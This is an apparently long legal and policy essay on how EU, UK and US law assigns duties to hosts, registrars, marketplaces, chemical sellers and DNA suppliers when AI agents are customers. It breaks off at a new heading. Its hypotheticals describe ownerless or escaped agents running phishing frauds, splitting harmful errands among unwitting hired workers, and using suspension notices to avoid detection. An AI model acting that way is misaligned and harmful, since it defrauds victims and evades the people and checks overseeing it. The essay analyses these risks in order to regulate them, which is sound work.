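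According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Maarten Herbosch argues that ordinary tort law can handle most harm from agents with a few adjustments. He is probably right about an agent that damages property because its developer trained it badly. His approach is less helpful to someone who loses only money and wants to sue a business that had no part in making the agent.

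### Changing the law by statute

Legislatures can define the wrong without mentioning anyone's intentions. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on the most advanced AI models, already do something similar. Both require large developers to plan for dangerous conduct by a model acting without meaningful human involvement, including conduct that would be a crime "if committed by a human". A legislature could use the same words in a rule for providers, making a host liable for knowingly helping an agent do what would be fraud if a person did it. Neither law does that now, since both apply to developers and address disasters rather than fraud against individuals.

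Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This should stop some operators from blaming their agents. But it only removes a defence, so the victim still has to prove every part of the claim. And a host that only rented out a server probably didn't develop, modify or use the agent.

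Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors (also summarised in The Regulatory Review) would place legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons. An agent that broke such a duty would commit a wrong, and a provider could be liable for aiding it. The A-corp proposal would achieve the same result by giving the agent a company, which can commit wrongs under existing law. Neither approach would help much with an agent outside the scheme unless the legislature also wrote a rule for the businesses that serve it.

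The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, would require consumer agents to act under permission that their users can limit and revoke, and to keep records of what they do. Those records could help the pensioner prove whether a person had ordered the fraud. The Regulatory Review does not mention any provision in the bill that would make a host liable for what a customer's agent did.

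Compensation doesn't have to depend on blame. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, compares ordinary liability with two alternatives: giving companies immunity in return for precautions such as outside audits, and paying victims from a no-fault scheme without proof of who was responsible. A no-fault scheme would suit the victims of an ownerless agent best, since it needs neither a wrongdoer nor a careless provider. It would need funding, though, and if every host paid the same amount, a host that ignored its customers' stated aims would pay no more than one that acted on them.

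## Duties of hosts and platforms in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, sets out much of what a host owes to the people its customers harm. Keller and Barata, in *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, describe it as a mix of immunities and obligations that builds on an EU directive from 2000. A host isn't liable for illegal material a customer stores unless it knows about the material and fails to act quickly. In the United States, a host can often ignore a complaint and still rely on Section 230.

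The DSA also covers foreign companies that offer services in the EU, so a US host with many European customers has to follow it.

### What ends a host's protection

Article 6, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), removes a host's protection once it has actual knowledge of illegal activity or content and fails to act. In a suit for damages, awareness of facts that made the illegality apparent is enough. A host that had seen both a copied login page and forty misspelled domain names could fail this test even if nobody there had connected them. Losing protection lets the victim's claim go ahead, but national law decides whether the host is liable.

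Under Recital 22 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a host doesn't count as knowing about particular illegal material merely because it is aware that some customers store such material, or because its software indexes everything they upload. This partly answers whether a company knows what only its software has processed. But a classifier that flags one customer's plan to commit fraud does something much more specific than indexing, and the recital doesn't settle whether the host knows of the plan before an employee opens the alert.

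Article 7 gives hosts less reason to avoid investigating than US law does, because a provider doesn't lose its liability protection merely for investigating in good faith. It can still lose that protection if it ignores what it finds.

Article 8 bars any general obligation to monitor what customers store or to look for signs of crime. A member state therefore can't require every host to read the instructions of every agent on its servers. A court can still order a host to deal with a particular case, such as a phishing page that keeps reappearing.

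A host that sells servers without asking for a name can also keep its protection, because under recital 20, making users impossible to identify doesn't in itself count as facilitating illegal activity. The host would lose its protection if it advertised its servers as suitable for such activity.

### Which providers the Act covers

The Act covers three classes of intermediary, each with its own conditions for protection. The businesses that might deal with the agent behind the fake bank site would probably fall into them like this:

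| Business | Likely class | How it keeps its protection |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar of the forty domains | Mere conduit (Article 4) | It doesn't start the transmission, choose who receives it or change its content |
| Network that stores temporary copies of the site to speed up delivery | Caching (Article 5) | Among other things, it deletes its copies once it knows the original is gone or an authority has ordered its removal |
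| Company that rents out the server | Hosting (Article 6) | It doesn't know of anything illegal, or acts quickly once it does |
| Marketplace | Hosting, and also an online platform | As for other hosts, but with extra duties |
| Payment processor | Probably none | No protection or duties under the Act |
| API vendor | Unclear | Depends on whether it stores or writes the material |

The registrar has the strongest protection, although it has seen the clearest sign of fraud. Protection under Article 4 doesn't depend on what the provider knows, so the registrar could probably keep it even after the bank had explained what the forty names were for, unless the registrar was deliberately working with the fraudster. A court could still order the registrar to act.

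The Act probably does not cover payment processors. Recitals 28 and 29 list many examples of intermediaries, from wireless networks to file storage, but no payment services. A processor transmits data for its customers, but its main service is moving money, which other EU laws regulate.

An API vendor might count as a host for files that its customers store with it. But the Digital Services Act's liability exemption for hosts covers only information that a customer provides, not information from the vendor itself (recital 18). A vendor whose model wrote a fake login page would have trouble arguing that the page came entirely from the customer.

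### Whether a plan is already illegal

Suppose a host finds a file on an agent's server with instructions for collecting passwords from a named bank's customers, but the agent hasn't yet built a fake login page or sent any emails. Article 3 of the Digital Services Act defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity, so whether the file is illegal depends mostly on national criminal law. A public call for terrorism is illegal as soon as someone posts it, and many countries punish some kinds of preparation or conspiracy. Where national law doesn't cover this kind of preparation, the file may be lawful until somebody acts on it. The host could then leave the agent's account open without losing its protection from liability, at least until the login page appeared.

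Article 18 requires a host to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities if it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that are "likely to take place" as well as those already under way, so a host that found instructions to poison a reservoir would have to report them even if the agent hadn't bought anything yet. It wouldn't have to report the planned bank fraud, which threatens only people's savings. The registrar would have no duty in either case, because Article 18 applies only to hosts.

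Recital 56 adds that the circumstances must reasonably justify the suspicion. A host could fairly conclude that an instruction to destroy humanity was a joke, especially if the agent had only posted about it. The recital also refers to a crime by the recipient of the service, the Act's term for a user. If an agent had thought of poisoning the reservoir on its own, the host could argue that no person was about to commit a crime. Article 18 itself is worded more broadly, and a host would be unwise to rely on that argument when people might die.

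### When an outsider complains

Article 16 requires every host, however small, to let anyone report illegal content electronically. A report should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, and normally include the sender's name and email address. If a diligent host could tell from the report, without a detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal, the host has actual knowledge of it.

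This works well for the bank. A copy of its login page at a misspelled address is easy to find and obviously fraudulent, so the host would have to remove it quickly to keep its protection. The host must also tell the bank what it decided and how to challenge the decision, which is more than AWS ordinarily tells people who report abuse.

The procedure is less useful against the agent itself. It covers specific items of information, so the host can comply by removing the page and leaving the account open. The agent could then publish another copy at the next of its forty addresses, and the bank would have to send another notice. Someone who knew what the agent was planning but had no web address to report might not be able to send a valid notice.

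A victim may be able to claim compensation directly from the host under Article 54, which gives users of a service the right to seek compensation for losses caused by a provider's breach of the Act. The Act defines users to include people looking for information, so the pensioner could argue that she became one by visiting the fake page. She would still have to show that the breach caused her loss, for instance because the host had left the bank's notice unread for two weeks before she typed in her password.

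### Who hears about a suspension

Article 3 defines a recipient of the service as a "natural or legal person" who uses it. An agent is neither, so the recipient is normally its operator. *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) explains that European law also generally binds an agent's user only within the authority they gave or appeared to give. An operator whose agent rented a server against instructions might therefore have no contract with the host, but could still be the recipient, because the definition depends on using the service, not on agreeing to pay for it.

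A host that suspends a customer over illegal content, or content that breaks its terms, must give reasons under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act. It must state the facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how the customer can challenge the decision. But it owes these reasons only if it knows the customer's electronic contact details. If an agent opened the account with its own mailbox, the explanation would go to the agent, which could use it to avoid detection next time. If the agent paid from a wallet and gave no address, the host would owe no explanation. The duty also doesn't apply to deceptive, high-volume commercial content, and recital 55 gives bots as an example of how people spread it.

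Customers of online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, also have at least six months to complain to the platform under Article 20. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on each complaint, so software can't reject one alone. Small platforms are exempt, and an ordinary cloud host isn't a platform because showing customers' content to the public isn't its main business. If a cloud host shut down a small business's server by mistake, it would have to give reasons, but the business would have to go to court if the host refused to reconsider.

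Article 20 doesn't obviously stop an operator from having an agent write the complaint. A platform might reasonably ask for proof that a person had authorised it, which an ownerless agent couldn't provide.

An ownerless agent could also leave the host without protection from liability, much as it could under Section 230. Article 6 protects the host only for information that a recipient provides, so it may not cover what an escaped agent stores. A court might extend the protection by treating whoever launched the agent as the recipient. Until one does, hosts have some legal reason to want a real person behind each account.

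The authorities may have trouble finding that person. They can order a provider to hand over information about a customer, but Article 10 limits such orders to what the provider has already collected for its service. A host that asked only for payment could supply little more than a wallet address and its server logs.

### Repeat offenders and sellers

Article 23 requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a warning. Content is manifestly illegal if a layperson could see, without any real analysis, that it is illegal. The platform has to consider how much of the user's content is illegal, how serious the violations are and, if possible, what the user intended. An agent that posts hundreds of fake investment offers would clearly qualify for suspension. But the rule doesn't apply to cloud hosts and allows only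 temporary suspensions, and a platform may not realise that a new account belongs to the same operator. The rule also covers only content, so it could never apply to an agent that buys things without posting anything.

Identity checks on marketplaces have a similar limit. Under Article 30, a marketplace must collect a trader's name, address, telephone number, email address, identity document and payment account details before the trader can sell to EU consumers. It must make its best efforts to check these details, and suspend a trader who doesn't correct false information. This would make it difficult for an agent to earn money by selling goods unless a person or company vouched for it. But the rule doesn't require buyers to identify themselves, so an agent could order supplies from an identified seller without the marketplace knowing who had sent the agent.

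### How the Commission has enforced the Act

The European Commission has fined three companies under the DSA, according to Tech Policy Press: X €120 million in December 2025, Temu €200 million in May 2026 and AliExpress €550 million in July. In the X case, the Commission objected partly to "verified" badges that anyone could buy without a meaningful identity check.

The other two fines enforced a duty that applies only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks their services create for society and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission found that Temu had underestimated the risk of illegal products and lacked solid evidence for its assessment (The Brussels Times, *EU hits Temu with largest-ever fine under Digital Services Act*). It found similar failings at AliExpress, and also found that the company hadn't taken effective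 measures against illegal products (European Commission, 2026, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and pointed to improvements it had made (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*).

The AliExpress investigation also covered how the company checked its traders' identities. Retail Insight Network reports that AliExpress settled several of these points with commitments in June 2025. The case took more than two years, from March 2024 to July 2026. A phishing site may last only days, so enforcement this slow can change how a platform runs its checks but can't stop a particular fraud.

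A case against Meta is closer to the problem of agents as customers. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accused the company of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. One preliminary finding was that Meta lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that posted these advertisements in bulk, often automatically. The Commission suggested that Meta verify its advertisers and share warning signs with banks.

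Advertisers are paying customers, so the Commission's finding against Meta would require a provider to find out who was paying it and watch for signs of fraud. The finding isn't final, and Meta can still respond. If the Commission confirms it, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The duty would still apply only to very large platforms. None of these cases concerned an ordinary cloud host or a harmful buyer.

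### What the AI Act requires of agents

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than the services they buy. It doesn't define "agent", but ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reports that agents can qualify as AI systems under the Commission's official guidance. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that an agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system. It also points out that when a company builds an agent on another company's model, the model's maker has duties concerning the model and the agent's builder has duties concerning the finished system. Whoever uses the agent professionally is its deployer and may have duties too.

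In July 2026, the EU postponed some of these duties. The law firm Cooley gives the current dates:

| Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain harmful uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; labelling deepfakes; the EU AI Office's enforcement powers |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on content from generative systems already on sale before August; bans on AI that makes child abuse images or sexual images of people without consent |
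| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices |

Registering domains and renting servers doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk, so the strictest duties usually wouldn't apply to it even in 2028. The 2025 bans are more relevant. The banned practices include using deceptive techniques that cause significant harm by distorting people's decisions, and exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age. An operator who used an agent to trick pensioners out of their savings could break both bans, as well as ordinary criminal law.

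The AI Act's transparency duty helps people more than it helps service providers. Companies that build agents must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. If an agent hires someone through a labour marketplace, that person should find out that it is AI. But the duty covers only direct contact with human beings, so it doesn't require an agent to identify itself when it opens an account through a host's automated sign-up page.

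The AI Act imposes almost no duties on businesses that merely sell to agents. It regulates those who build, use, import or distribute AI systems, and a company doesn't become any of these by renting an agent a server or processing its payment. Article 25 makes a small exception for businesses that supply services used in a high-risk system, which will have to agree in writing to give the system's maker the information and help it needs to comply. That could include a cloud company, but the purpose is to help the maker rather than to identify dangerous customers.

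API vendors that make the models they sell often have more duties than those that only resell access to somebody else's model. The makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks to society, and report serious incidents. They might monitor customers to meet these duties, but the Act doesn't require them to check each customer.

### Liability for defective software

The revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue companies that put defective software on the market. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence.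 In some cases where technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, they can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so the pensioner couldn't use it to recover her savings. People who fell ill from a poisoned reservoir could sue the agent's developer, or the company whose model it used, if they could show that the software was defective. Proving a defect may be difficult when the software did what a malicious operator asked. A court would consider what safety the public was entitled to expect and how people could foreseeably use the product, so a model that readily helped with poisonings might well be defective.

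A host would rarely be liable under the directive. The directive can cover an online service that a product depends on if the product's maker integrated the service and the service was itself defective. A server that worked properly isn't defective just because its customer caused harm. A marketplace could be liable for a defective product if it presented the product as its own, but not merely because a buyer used a sound product to hurt someone.

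### The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act

The UK has kept a similar protection from liability for hosts, which comes from the EU's 2000 directive. The Online Safety Act 2023 adds duties for search engines and for user-to-user services, where users can encounter content from other users. The Act covers social networks, forums and many marketplaces, including foreign ones with a significant number of UK users. Since March 2025, user-to-user services have had to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps against it, and remove it swiftly once they are aware of it. They must give priority to certain crimes, including fraud and terrorism.

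Unlike the DSA, the Online Safety Act deals with bots explicitly. Under section 55, a bot that the platform doesn't control can count as a user if it interacts with other users' content. So a platform can't ignore a fraudulent post just because software wrote it.

For crimes that require intent, Section 192 requires the platform to consider the state of mind of a person who can be *assumed* to control the bot, or of the actual controller if it knows who that is, rather than look for intent in the bot. If an ownerless agent posted fake investment offers, the platform could treat them as fraud without finding anyone who had planned it. This avoids the difficulty that would probably defeat an aiding claim against a US host, but only for deciding whether content is illegal. It doesn't give the victim a right to compensation from the platform.

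The Act doesn't cover most of the services an agent would buy. Registrars, payment processors and companies that only rent out servers aren't user-to-user services, and the Act exempts email. The fake bank site isn't covered either, because its visitors see only what the fraudster put there. The Act would, however, cover an advertisement the agent placed on a labour marketplace for someone to collect parcels of stolen goods.

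Ofcom, the UK regulator, said in 2024 that the Online Safety Act applies to AI services that let users share content or chatbots with each other, and to those that search the web. A model that privately answers one customer's agent may fall into neither category. In February 2026 the government announced plans to extend the duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. This would mainly affect what a model produces, not what its customer then buys elsewhere.

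Ofcom's early fines had little to do with automated users. In October 2025 it fined the US message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for its risk assessment and other information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US court, arguing that the regulator had no authority over it. In December Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million for failing to check visitors' ages properly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

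If a service still refuses to comply, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment processors and advertising companies to stop dealing with it. This is one of the few ways the Act can require a payment processor to drop a customer. Such an order could work against a forum run by an agent, even if nobody knew who the operator was, because it would bind the processor. But the processor wouldn't have to look for such customers, and Ofcom can't use the power against an agent that runs no regulated service and only spends money.

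## Duties of sellers and marketplaces to refuse a dangerous purchase

European and British platform rules mostly concern what customers publish, so they hardly affect an agent that only buys things. But a few laws on dangerous goods require sellers to ask what a product is for and judge whether the answer is believable, which almost no host has to do before renting out a server. The European Union has a particularly detailed law of this kind for explosives precursors, chemicals that people can turn into homemade explosives.

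### Asking what a chemical is for

The European Union (2019) regulation has applied since February 2021 and covers 18 substances, many of which have ordinary uses in farming, cleaning or industry. Nine are *restricted*, which means sellers may not supply them above a set concentration to anyone acting outside their trade or profession. Member states can license private buyers, but only for four of the nine. The other nine are *reportable*, which means anyone may buy them but sellers must report suspicious purchases.

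A business can buy a restricted substance if it needs it for its work. The seller has to check this for each sale:

1. It asks for proof of identity from someone entitled to represent the business.
2. It asks for the company's name, address, trade, and tax or registration number.
3. It asks what the substance is for.
4. It assesses whether that use fits the trade.
5. It keeps the records for 18 months.

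A seller that has checked the same customer within the past year can skip the questions, unless the new order differs significantly from earlier ones. The fourth step goes beyond a bank's identity check. A translation agency that ordered industrial acid would fail it even if all its documents were genuine.

Article 9 lists five signs that a purchase of any of the 18 substances is suspicious: the customer is unclear about the intended use, seems unfamiliar with it or can't explain it plausibly, wants unusual quantities or combinations, won't prove their identity or address, or insists on an unusual form of payment, such as a lot of cash. A seller must report an order to a national contact point within 24 hours of considering it suspicious, giving its reasons and, if possible, the customer's identity. The duty has no minimum purchase value and covers attempted purchases, so a seller must also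 report a suspicious customer who gives up when questioned.

Under Article 9 of the regulation, a seller "may refuse" a suspicious order but doesn't have to. The regulation bans a sale only when the substance is restricted and the customer isn't entitled to it.

Online marketplaces have lighter duties. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) explain that a marketplace is only an intermediary, so it doesn't have to verify buyers or their licences. It must tell its sellers about the rules, help them comply, and detect and report suspicious transactions. If it has reasonable procedures and still misses one, it isn't liable under the regulation. This would be a fairly sensible standard for a hosting company, since it doesn't punish a business for failing to catch every criminal.

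The regulation deals with ownerless agents better than most other laws that might apply to them. Only a person, company or public body can be a professional user, and the seller must see proof of a real individual's identity. An ownerless agent therefore can't lawfully buy a restricted substance. If it ordered a reportable substance and couldn't say who it was buying for, the seller would have good reason to report the order. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) are meant to help sellers apply these rules, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the regulation authoritatively, and it doesn't seem to have considered an agent as a buyer.

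It is hard to tell how many attacks the regulation has prevented. According to its recitals, the 2013 law it replaced had not adequately stopped criminals from getting precursors. The European Commission started work on another revision in July 2024 and held a consultation, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, that closed in June 2025. The Commission used it to ask about the threat from alternative precursors, because the regulation can do little about substances that aren't on its list. Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law, lists the new version as in preparation in *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*.

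### Checking the customers of DNA companies

DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order and ship it to laboratories. Almost all of their customers do harmless research, but some sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus. Companies can compare each requested sequence with known sequences of concern, and check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to buy it.

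US screening began as voluntary. The Department of Health and Human Services first issued guidance in 2010 and revised it in *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). In April 2024, the White House made screening a condition of federal research money, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes. Researchers with federal life sciences grants would have to buy from companies that followed the framework. The companies would vouch for their own compliance, which included screening customers and reporting suspicious orders to the FBI, according to a forum summary, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*.

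In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the replacement took 18 months. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in the journal *Science*, describes the policy the government published on 5 November 2026. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from officially approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen their orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, until about October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST, which has to oversee it, would get enough money to do so.

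The policy doesn't cover buyers without federal funding, so it wouldn't cover an agent spending its operator's own money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close this gap. Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, hopes that companies will screen every customer once they have to screen some. This seems likely where one system handles all of a company's orders, but the policy doesn't require it.

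The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a Senate bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States. Companies would have to verify each customer's identity and legitimacy, with exemptions for clearly harmless products and faster review for institutions such as universities. Auditors would check the companies' work and place test orders at random intervals. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000, and an individual up to $500,000.

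The faster review would save honest laboratories a lot of time, but it depends on the institution knowing who is ordering in its name. A university's good record is weak evidence about an agent that a student has connected to the laboratory's account. The university could limit this risk by having a named employee approve each order.

Mandatory screening of gene synthesis orders has broad support. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials have called for it, along with mandatory record keeping. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds support in both parties and in the industry, but warns that companies could gain too much influence over the rules. Companies that screen carefully have a commercial reason to want a law, since they can lose orders to companies that don't. AEI's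 *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that mandatory screening would reverse this disadvantage, because companies that refused to comply would lose access to the world's largest market.

Tests suggest that voluntary screening left large gaps. In a study reported in 2024, Esvelt and colleagues, with the FBI's approval, ordered pieces of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them sent the material. Because the researchers disguised their orders, the result shows that most of these companies would supply a customer who was trying to get past their checks, which are meant to stop such customers. It doesn't show that the companies would fill an open request for the virus.

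The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers.

### The sodium nitrite lawsuits

The EU regulation names dangerous products before anyone sells them, while in the United States a court may have to decide after a sale whether the shop should have restricted the product. One example is sodium nitrite, a poisonous chemical that laboratories and meat processors use. In 2020 and 2021, four people aged 17 to 27 bought it on Amazon and used it to end their lives, and their families sued the company. According to *Seattle Times* reporter Halverson (2026), families have filed at least ten such lawsuits against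 Amazon since 2022, over deaths in 28 families.

*Ruth Scott et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc* (Whitener, 2026), the majority opinion of the Washington Supreme Court, sets out the families' allegations. Bereaved parents contacted Amazon's customer service as early as 2018. In March 2021, the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Amazon and one supplier. The supplier withdrew its product immediately, but Amazon kept selling other brands and had no way of checking buyers' ages. The families also allege that eBay and Etsy had removed the chemical from their sites by 2020. Nobody has proved any of this yet, because the court was deciding only whether the case could continue.

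The families argue that Amazon was negligent because it knew vulnerable people were buying a product with no legitimate household use in order to harm themselves, and didn't take reasonable care to prevent it. They don't claim that Amazon knew what any particular customer was planning.

Earlier courts had sided with Amazon. According to the law firm Dechert (2024), a federal court saw no link between the deaths and any failure to warn, since the label carried a warning and the buyers wanted the product because it was dangerous. The state appeals court relied on an old rule that suicide is a superseding cause, a later act that relieves all earlier contributors of responsibility.

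On 19 February 2026 the Washington Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court. It held that Amazon owed its customers reasonable care, and that a buyer's suicide does not automatically relieve the seller of responsibility. A jury should decide whether these deaths were a foreseeable result of selling sodium nitrite. The ruling also lets a similar case in the federal appeals court go ahead, according to Courthouse News Service's *Washington justices revive sodium nitrite suicide suit against Amazon* (2026).

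Amazon argued that there is no principled way to decide how much misuse of a product should oblige a shop to stop selling it. The court said it was too early in the case for that argument. But a jury will eventually have to face the question, because people also hurt themselves with knives and ladders, and nobody thinks shops should stop selling those. The families' best answer is probably that sodium nitrite has no household use, so restricting it would barely affect ordinary shoppers.

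This reasoning could help people poisoned with a chemical that an agent ordered. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court decided that general knowledge of misuse didn't make the platforms liable for aiding it. The families' negligence claim, however, depends on what Amazon knew about a product and its buyers in general, so a chemical seller could owe a duty of care without ever seeing the agent's instructions. The Amazon ruling interprets only Washington law and concerns buyers who harmed themselves, so a court would have to extend it to cover someone whom an agent's operator had poisoned. A victim could argue for that extension because the opinion relies on a general duty not to expose others to harm from a third party's foreseeable conduct.

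Two justices went further in separate opinions. Justice González rejected the idea that Amazon's recommendation software was neutral, because Amazon had built it to sell more products. Justice Mungia would have held that sellers of such products must also warn buyers about what the product does. If an agent does the shopping, a warning on a web page might not reach a person, so a careful seller would also have to print it on the package or send it to the agent's operator.

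### Laws that check sellers and ignore buyers

The main US law on identity in online marketplaces, the INFORM Consumers Act, would not have helped these families. Congress passed it to curb sales of stolen and counterfeit goods. Since June 2023, it has required marketplaces to collect and verify the bank details, tax number and contact details of sellers with at least 200 sales of new goods and $5,000 in revenue within 12 months. Those who make $20,000 a year on the marketplace must also disclose their name and contact details to customers. In September 2025 Temu agreed to pay $2 million to settle FTC charges that it had broken the Act.

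The Act does not require a marketplace to identify buyers or ask what a product is for. It would cover an agent only if the agent were a high-volume seller. Congress was worried about dishonest sellers cheating honest customers, but when a harmful agent buys from an honest seller, the danger comes from the customer.

The trader checks in the EU's Digital Services Act have the same limit, and so does a marketplace duty in a draft EU law on chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Marketplaces would have to check that a seller had the right authorisation before publishing its listing. Two committees of the European Parliament backed the draft in November by 85 votes to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026).

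### Hiring people to do part of the job

An AI agent can hire a person to sign for a parcel or visit a shop. *OpenClaw* (2026), a technology column, describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents book people for errands, pickups and meetings. The agent searches a database by location, skills and hourly rate, sends a booking command, and pays in stablecoin after the person has done the job. By 4 February 2026, days after the launch, more than 40,400 people had registered but only 46 agents had connected. These figures don't include the number of jobs completed.

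An agent could divide a harmful job so that nobody it hired knew what the whole job was. One person might collect a parcel, another drive it across town, and a third leave it at an address. Each would be doing an ordinary errand and would have no reason to refuse.

Human plotters have already used people in this way. Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, died in 2017 after two women smeared a nerve agent on his face at an airport in Malaysia. Both said the men who hired them had told them it was a prank for a television show. Prosecutors dropped the murder charges, although one woman pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. Those men had to recruit and rehearse the women in person, whereas an AI agent could recruit strangers by text message and tell each a different story.

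The marketplace is better placed than the workers to notice a dangerous purchase, because it can see all the jobs that one customer books. But no law like the explosives regulation seems to require it to check, and if agents book through an API, its employees may never read the requests. A marketplace could still take a few simple steps voluntarily, such as telling workers who is behind a job and giving them an easy way to report an odd one.

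Hiring a person can also make an agent easier to catch. If the agent sends someone to buy a restricted chemical, that person has to show identification and explain what the chemical is for. A worker who doesn't know what it is for is the kind of customer that Article 9 requires sellers to report.

### Which warning signs still work

Many of these warning signs depend on the buyer being a person who might be nervous or badly prepared. Some of them change much more than others when the buyer is an agent.

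| Warning sign | What changes when an agent buys |
|---|---|
| Implausible occupation | An agent can write a convincing account of any job, so the seller has to check the business independently |
| Hesitation or vague answers | A dishonest agent shows neither, and an honest one may simply not know |
| Refusal to prove identity | Still useful if the seller insists, though a valid document doesn't reveal the purpose |
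| Odd delivery address | Changes little, because physical goods have to arrive somewhere |
| Odd quantity or combination | Still useful within one shop, though honest agents may also order strangely |
| Unusual payment | Becomes less useful as payments by agents become normal |

Treating hesitation as a warning sign could do more harm than good when the buyer is an AI agent. A farmer's agent may have only a shopping list and be unable to say what a chemical is for, while a bomber's agent may have a detailed story ready. A seller that judged them by their answers would report the farmer and supply the bomber. It would do better to contact the operator directly and hold the order until a person replied. This would inconvenience the customer very little when the goods take days to arrive anyway.

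The delivery address is probably the most reliable sign. A seller can find out whether a laboratory exists at an address and whether it ordered anything. The EU regulation's recitals suggest checking a private buyer's licence at the door, so a person has to be there to show it. That person might be a hired stranger, but investigators would at least have someone to question.

Sellers could learn more from the pattern of orders if they shared information. The Senate bill would have DNA companies report worrying orders to a shared system, designed to protect customers' privacy, that could detect patterns no single company would see. Explosives sellers in the EU do something similar when they report attempted purchases to a national contact point. Sharing matters more when the customer is an agent, because an agent can try the next shop within seconds of a refusal.

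### Why computing is harder to check

Checking why each customer wants a product is practical when few people buy it. A chemical supplier that received 1,000 orders a year for restricted substances and spent 20 minutes on each would need about 333 hours, or two months of one employee's time. A host that spent as long on each of 1,000,000 agent accounts would need about 333,000 hours, or roughly 170 full-time employees for a year. The host could automate the checks, but it would then be relying on software to assess whether another program's explanation was plausible.

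Even with enough staff, the host wouldn't learn much by asking customers why they want a server. A seller of industrial acid can question an order from a translation agency, which has no obvious use for acid. But translators, farmers and fraudsters can all use a server, and all can truthfully say they want to run a website. India's rule that hosts must record why customers want their services has this weakness. A customer can also change what the server is used for after the sale, running a real shop one week and sending phishing emails the next.

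Unlike a chemical seller, though, a host can cut the customer off after the sale. It has less need to judge the customer's purpose correctly at the start, provided somebody responds when traffic or complaints suggest misuse.

Some digital products are more like DNA, because the seller can see the danger in the order itself. Forty misspellings of a bank's name are suspicious whoever buys them, so a domain registrar could compare each requested name with a list of banks without asking the customer anything. Many newer domain endings already have a simple version of this check. For at least the first 90 days after general registration opens, buyers get a warning if their chosen name exactly matches a trademark on a central list. A check for misspellings would raise more false alarms, since banks and their critics buy such names too. When a name matches, the registrar could reasonably ask for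 proof of identity and a reason before activating it, which would affect only the few customers who want a name resembling a bank's.

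## Reporting, suspending and coordinating once a harmful aim is known

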